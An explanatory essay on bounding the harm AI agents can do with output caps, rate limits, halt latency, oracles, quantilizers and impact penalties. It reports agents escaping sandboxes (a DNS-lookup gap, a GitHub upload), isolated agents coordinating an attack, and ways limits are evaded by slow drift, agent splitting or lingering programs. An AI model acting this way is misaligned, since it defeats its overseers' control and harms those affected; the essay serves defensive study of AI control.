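A fixed clamp needs no sensors, no model of the plant and no optimisation, so it has few ways to fail. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) limits the positions and speeds of a simulated F-18's control surfaces using only simple arithmetic. If a camera fails and a filter that relies on it accepts every command, a clamp still keeps each command within its cap.

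A clamp also makes the filter's task easier. Suppose the filter takes half a second to detect the lorry and start braking at 3.5 m/s², and the policy accelerates as hard as it can in the meantime. With the policy's acceleration capped at 2 m/s², a car that starts at 20 m/s needs 73 metres to stop. Without the cap, a car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² needs 93 metres. The clamp reduces the margin the filter needs by 20 metres, without using any information about the lorry.

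## Applying output and rate limits to AI agents

An AI agent that acts through software is a language model running in a loop. A program sends the model a task, carries out each command the model writes and returns the result. The commands may search files, run programs, send messages or spend money. Operators restrict which commands an agent may use, how much it may spend in one payment and how many actions it may take per minute. These restrictions resemble the limits on a car's steering, and some of the same arithmetic applies.

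### Counterparts of the clamp and the rate limit

| In a machine | In a software agent |
|---|---|
| Cap on the size of an output | Permissions, and the largest single payment or transfer |
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or bytes per second |
| How strongly the plant responds to an output | Effect per action |
| State of the plant | Files, accounts, running programs, and what people have read |
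| Time to harm | Time available for stopping the agent |

Suppose an agent refunds unhappy customers, with at most $50 per refund and ten refunds a minute. The company's loss behaves like a tank that accumulates its input. In the worst case it grows by $500 a minute and reaches $10,000 after 20 minutes. If a supervisor can always stop the agent within five minutes, the loss cannot exceed $2,500. In general, if no action can do more harm than g, and the limiter permits at most N actions before somebody stops the agent, then

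total harm ≤ g·N.

N depends on how the limiter counts. A common design permits a burst of B actions at once and r per second after that, so N = B + r·T over T seconds. If a cap instead resets at a fixed hour, the agent can use the full limit twice in quick succession. With a limit of 100 transfers a day that resets at midnight, it can make 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after.

Rate limits can also cause delays in software. If an agent issues 20 requests a minute and the limiter lets 10 through and queues the rest, 300 requests are waiting after half an hour, and the newest will run 30 minutes late. If the agent adjusts prices, its changes would take effect after the market had moved, and they could make prices swing, much as late corrections can make an aircraft oscillate. A limiter that refuses excess requests avoids the queue, provided the agent doesn't keep retrying them.

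Most software limits block an oversized action instead of shrinking it. A clamp that turned an $80 payment into a $50 one would leave a bill partly paid. But blocking can also do damage partway through a task, for example if the agent has withdrawn money from one account and the limiter blocks the deposit into the other. Databases prevent this by grouping steps so that either all take effect or none do, but few other systems that agents use offer this.

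### Money and data

The bound g·N is most useful for things a computer can count, and money is the clearest case. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses cap spending on the cards they issue per purchase, per day, week, month or year, or over a card's lifetime. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, an agent pays with a token that specifies one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. If the software that checks the token works, the merchant can't collect more than that amount, even if somebody has tricked or hijacked the agent.

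A spending cap needs an up-to-date total of the agent's spending. If the total lags by 30 seconds and the agent makes one $50 purchase a second, it can overspend by $1,500 before the cap takes effect. Limiting purchases per minute reduces this overspending.

The cap also covers only what the agent spends. An agent that manages an online shop can lose more by changing a laptop's price from $900 to $9 than by buying anything, and the payment token doesn't limit price changes. A small purchase can also have effects far beyond its cost. An agent can text every customer of a small business for a few dollars, and a refund would not undo the messages.

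Data leaving a computer network is also easy to count. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had begun to limit outbound traffic from the secure systems that hold its model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Because the weights are very large, the limit makes copying them slow. Unusual traffic can also trigger an alarm, and security systems can then block it.

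The table illustrates the arithmetic with a limit of 1 megabyte per second on each channel, which is not Anthropic's figure.

| What leaves the network | Size | One channel | Ten channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 27.8 hours |
| The same weights, stored at a quarter of the precision | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours |
| A list of a million customers | 200 megabytes | 3 min 20 s | 20 s |
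| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

As with the bound for a tank, the time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the total rate. For a given size and rate, the thief's motives and skill make no difference, but a more skilful thief can reduce the size by compressing the weights or raise the rate by finding another channel. Someone who walks out with a disk bypasses the network limit altogether. Anthropic partly addresses this with other measures, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. The limit doesn't protect small secrets such as keys, which can be copied almost at once at any practical rate.

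Slowing the theft enough to rely on occasional inspections would require a much lower limit. All channels together would have to stay below about 32 kilobytes per second for a terabyte to take a year to send. A service that sends its customers 4 megabytes of text per second could not operate under that limit, so its operator would need to distinguish answers to customers from other traffic.

In its 2025 report on the protections, Anthropic describes these controls as preliminary and experimental. It expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone notices is very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into much of its network. An early benefit was that setting limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems. It says it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

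### Small commands with large effects

For most other actions, nobody knows g. A car's response to a newton-metre of torque varies, but engineers can measure and bound it. In software, a command of a dozen characters can delete one file or an entire archive. Under a limit of ten actions per second, an agent that may delete only one database record per action needs 11.6 days to delete ten million records, while an agent that may use a command that deletes a whole table needs one action.

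Operators can restore a bound by limiting the effect instead of the command. If a database refuses any request that would change more than 100 records, an agent limited to ten requests a second can change at most 1,000 records a second. Operators can also make actions reversible. If deleted files go to a recycle bin that the agent can't empty, they can be recovered until the bin deletes them 30 days later. Holding each outgoing payment for an hour adds an hour to the time to harm. Steering commands in a car can't be held this way, because they have to take effect almost immediately.

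Permissions can also be harmful in combination. Reading customer files may be harmless for an agent that can't send anything out, and sending e-mail may be harmless for one that has no secrets, but an agent with both permissions can leak the files. With 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider, and the order of the actions may matter too. Checks on individual actions can therefore approve every step of a sequence that has an unacceptable outcome. OpenAI writes that many safety controls for AI assistants block or approve individual actions, and that this no longer suffices for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks.

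The ellipsoid method from earlier needs a model of the plant, and nobody has a model of the internet and its users. Parts of that system are also runaway plants. If an agent uses one action to release a program that copies itself once an hour, and every copy does the same, there are about a million copies after 20 hours.

The most reliable remedy is to shrink the plant, meaning the system the agent can act on. An agent in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with a copy of the data and no network can damage only the copy. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without an internet connection, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This protection holds only if the isolation has no gaps. In September 2026, one of the company's agents in training sent a few questions to a chatbot on the internet through a gap in the filtering of network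 address lookups, which the designers had not counted as a channel.

### Programs that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent sets its output to zero, but the system it acts on may keep changing. Suppose an agent starts a program that sends 100 e-mails a second, and the operator stops the agent a minute later. If nobody notices the program for an hour, it sends 360,000 e-mails. Limiting the agent to one action a minute would have made no difference, because starting the program took only one action.

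A limit protects more when it is enforced where the effect occurs. A cap of 1,000 messages an hour on the mail server applies to the agent, its programs and anything those programs start. Operators can also give the agent temporary credentials and cancel them when it stops, which cuts off every program that depends on them. Cancelling credentials does not stop programs the agent has placed on outside computers, or people who are already acting on its messages.

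Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. If an agent halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, staff may be unable to open either copy. Such tasks need a tested way to finish or undo the work without the agent.

### Counting agents together

Software agents are easy to copy, so a limit on each agent does little to limit what a group can do. If each agent may take one action a second, 1,200 agents may take 72,000 actions a minute. The researchers who calculated limits for trucks faced the same problem with a fixed number of vehicles, and their caps added up to roughly the same total however many trucks there were. The number of agents, however, can change during a task, and an agent with permission to start others can raise the group's total without exceeding its own limit.

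Operators have to count agents together, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It also found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A group of agents can therefore do more harm than the sum of what each could do alone, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

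A shared budget limits the combined actions of a group of agents, because all of them must wait when it runs out. But one faulty agent can use up the budget and stop the rest from working, so operators may need a cap on each agent as well. The budget also has to cover agents in other companies that use the same bank, server or supplier, and only that bank, server or supplier can count them.

Large groups of AI agents are already in use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent were limited to one action per minute, the group could still take 600,000 actions an hour.

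### Thirty-five seconds

The time-to-harm test, which requires that detection, reaction and recovery finish before harm occurs, also applies to agents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, covers one part of this test, giving 35 seconds as the longest time between an order to halt a research job and the end of the model's output.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that tracks every research job running a model, including the agents used in training and testing. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed because the software caches recent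 permissions for a short time instead of looking them up at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop.

The halt works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. But it only cuts off the model's output, so a program the agent has already started elsewhere may keep running.

If 1,200 agents each took one action a second, they would take 42,000 actions in 35 seconds. If each action were a $50 payment, the total would be $2.1 million. The 35-second delay would hardly matter if each action only added a line to a draft document.

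The delay before the halt order can be much longer. Stan (2026) describes the September chatbot incident in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Only one agent reached the chatbot, but the table shows how many actions 1,200 agents could take in each interval at one action per second each.

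| Interval | Length | Actions by the illustrative group |
|---|---|---|
| First question to alert | About 12 minutes | 864,000 |
| Alert to acknowledgement | 3 minutes | 216,000 |
| Alert to end of the run | About 2.5 hours | 10.8 million |
| Halt order to end of output, with Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 42,000 |

If the employee had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and Control Room had used its full 35 seconds, the group could have taken about 1.1 million actions in total. Less than 4% of them would have occurred in those final 35 seconds. In a case like this, OpenAI would gain more from halving the detection time than from making the halt instantaneous.

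An operator can also run the test backwards to choose a rate limit. Suppose 15 minutes and 35 seconds pass between the first bad action and the end of output, and the operator can tolerate at most 1,000 actions by the whole group in that time. Each of the 1,200 agents may then act only about once every 19 minutes. If detection and the decision took no time, the limit would be one action per agent every 42 seconds, which is still too slow for most work. Limiting the copying of weights is much easier. At 1 megabyte per second, less than a gigabyte of a one-terabyte model leaves in the same period.

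### Low-bandwidth oracles

One of the oldest proposals for limiting AI systems far more capable than their operators is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still do harm, because people act on them and a capable oracle could word them to manipulate readers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) therefore proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose each answer from a short list. It earns its reward for each question separately, so it has no reason to influence later questions.

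An agent that picks one answer from a fixed list of L answers conveys at most log₂ L bits of information. If the list has eight answers, which is at most three bits, people can consider beforehand what they would do on receiving each one and remove any that would be dangerous to act on. They can't review every possible 1,000-word essay this way.

A short calculation shows how the length of the list limits the harm. Let Hᵢ be the harm that follows from answer i, where harm is never negative. The worst answer can do no more harm than all of them added together, so

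max Hᵢ ≤ H₁ + … + H_L = L × (average harm of a random answer).

An oracle that answers only yes or no can do at most twice the expected harm of a coin toss, whatever its motive or intelligence. With L possible answers, it can do at most L times the expected harm of picking one at random, so the factor for 1,024 possible answers is 1,024. Over k questions in a row, the factor is Lᵏ because the oracle can use the combination of its answers. For 20 yes-or-no questions, that is about a million.

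Even a one-bit answer can lead to enormous harm, for example if engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe and build it because the answer is "yes". The inequality still holds, but it gives little reassurance, since a coin toss would have led them to build an unsafe reactor half the time. A defender of the oracle design would reply that nobody should ask an oracle such a question unless they have another way to check the answer. The safeguard then depends partly on the people who choose the questions.

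The short list also limits the oracle's uses. It can choose among eight drug candidates that chemists have already proposed, but it can't design a new one. Chemists can get around this by asking it to design a molecule piece by piece, at three bits per answer. Together, the answers form a complete design that nobody has checked, and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes limiting how strongly a system optimises instead of how much it can express. An ordinary optimiser chooses the action with the highest expected score, which may be one that no person would take if the score leaves out something important. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions the designer considers fairly safe, such as those human employees take. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks from them at random,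 in proportion to how common they are in the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, for example, the quantilizer picks from the best tenth of what employees would do. Any action becomes at most ten times as likely as it was before. More generally, if γ(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

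If one employee action in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous or why. Taylor also shows that no other method achieves a higher expected score while guaranteeing that expected harm is at most 100 times the employee's, however harm is measured.

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens over repeated choices. Suppose a system must enter a safe's six-digit code one digit at a time. Typing at random opens the safe once in a million attempts on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each digit separately can pick the best of the ten digits every time. If it has the code and opening the safe raises its score, it opens the safe on every attempt. Each choice stays within the bound, since typing one digit is harmless in itself. Over k choices, however, the limit on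 harm grows from 1/q to (1/q)ᵏ times the rate under random choice, which is a million times for six digits.

Applying q to the whole sequence fixes this. The quantilizer then ranks complete six-digit codes, keeps the best tenth and picks one, so it opens the safe at most once in 100,000 attempts. On long tasks, this leaves very little room to improve on the employees the system imitates. To keep the total factor at ten over 100 equal choices, each choice can use q = 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977. The system then discards the worst 2.3% of options at each choice and otherwise behaves like the employees.

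A quantilizer's safety guarantee also depends on its base distribution. If employees would cause a disaster once in 1,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has no useful guarantee. A model trained to imitate employees may also be inaccurate about rare, disastrous actions. The base distribution must also describe the system's actual situation. Records of employees who each sent 20 e-mails a day don't show what happens when 1,200 copies of a system each send one every second.

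A quantilizer is also less useful than a full optimiser by design. Someone who wants a better plan than any employee would come up with has to use a very small q, which makes the bound very loose. Defenders can answer that many jobs need only the work of a good employee, done quickly and cheaply. For those jobs, q = 0.1 may be enough.

### Impact penalties

A third proposal subtracts a penalty from the system's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world:

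reward = task reward − λ·impact,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) discuss this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The designer doesn't have to list every possible harm, because most harms involve some large change. The difficulty is to say what counts as a change, and compared with what.

A designer can penalise each step or the total change. Suppose a system is trying to move a quantity by 10 units, and the penalty is the square of the change.

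| Number of equal steps | Penalty on each step, added up | Penalty on the total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

When a squared penalty applies to each step, the system can avoid almost all of it by moving slowly. Slow drift gets past per-step limits on machines in the same way. A penalty proportional to the size of each change, without squaring, totals 10 in every row, so smaller steps don't reduce it. But if the designer ignores changes below some threshold, the system can again avoid the penalty by drifting slowly.

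Penalising the total change also causes problems. If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the system has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as a colleague's edits to a shared document. Designers can instead measure change from what would have happened had the system done nothing, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe a problem with that baseline in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). In their example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end. The vase would have broken had the robot done nothing, so the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

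A stepwise baseline avoids this because it is recomputed at each step as what would happen if the system did nothing from then on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The same baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent starts a program that will delete an archive next week, then at every later step doing nothing also leads to the archive being deleted. The penalty must therefore apply when the agent starts the program and include a forecast of what the program will do, which again requires a model of the plant.

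*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) measures impact by how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a vase makes some goals impossible, and acquiring an administrator's password makes many goals easier, so both count as impact. Penalizing these changes prevented several kinds of side effect in small grid-shaped games, even when the other goals were chosen at random. These games have few objects and a fixed set of moves, so the results are weak evidence about an agent with access to a company's servers.

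As with robots, a penalty is also weaker than a limit, because the system will incur the penalty if the task reward is large enough. If the penalty weight λ is too large, the system will do nothing. When there are several agents, the penalty has to cover their combined effect. Otherwise, 100 agents could share a job that the penalty would deter one agent from doing, and each agent's penalty would be too small to deter it.

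### A bound or an estimate

The strongest argument for simple limits is that they require no knowledge of the agent's goals. A $100 payment token limits spending to $100 whether the agent is careful, confused or following instructions hidden on a web page. Training methods that might make an agent trustworthy offer no comparable guarantee.

These limits may still not keep people safe, because the operator can calculate the bound g·N only by knowing g, the largest harm that any one action could do. For a payment token, the largest financial loss is known, and a more capable agent can't raise it. For an agent that writes its own computer commands, the operator usually has only an estimate from watching earlier agents. A more capable agent may do much more with the same number of commands, partly because it can choose when to act. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour looking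 for a vulnerability in its sandbox, found one and used it to upload its work to the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, so an operator who had measured the effect per action with them would have set g too low.

Defenders can set bounds on an agent's effects instead of estimating them. They can replace a general command line with a short list of tools, such as one that refunds an order up to $50 and one that reads an order's status. This makes the largest effect of each tool much easier to establish. But the agent can do only what somebody has built a tool for, and much of a capable agent's value comes from handling cases nobody foresaw.

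Human approval is another strict limit, but it is expensive. If a person needs one minute to check an action, 1,200 agents each taking one action per second would require 72,000 people checking at once. A smaller staff could keep up by checking faster, but they would then approve commands they hadn't understood.

Operators can reduce this drawback by setting strict limits only on actions that can't be undone. An agent might edit drafts without limit, send ten e-mails an hour, and delete backups only with a person's approval. Someone first has to correctly identify which actions can be undone, and that can depend on the state of the system. For example, an agent can undo an edit to a draft, but not after a scheduled program has published it.
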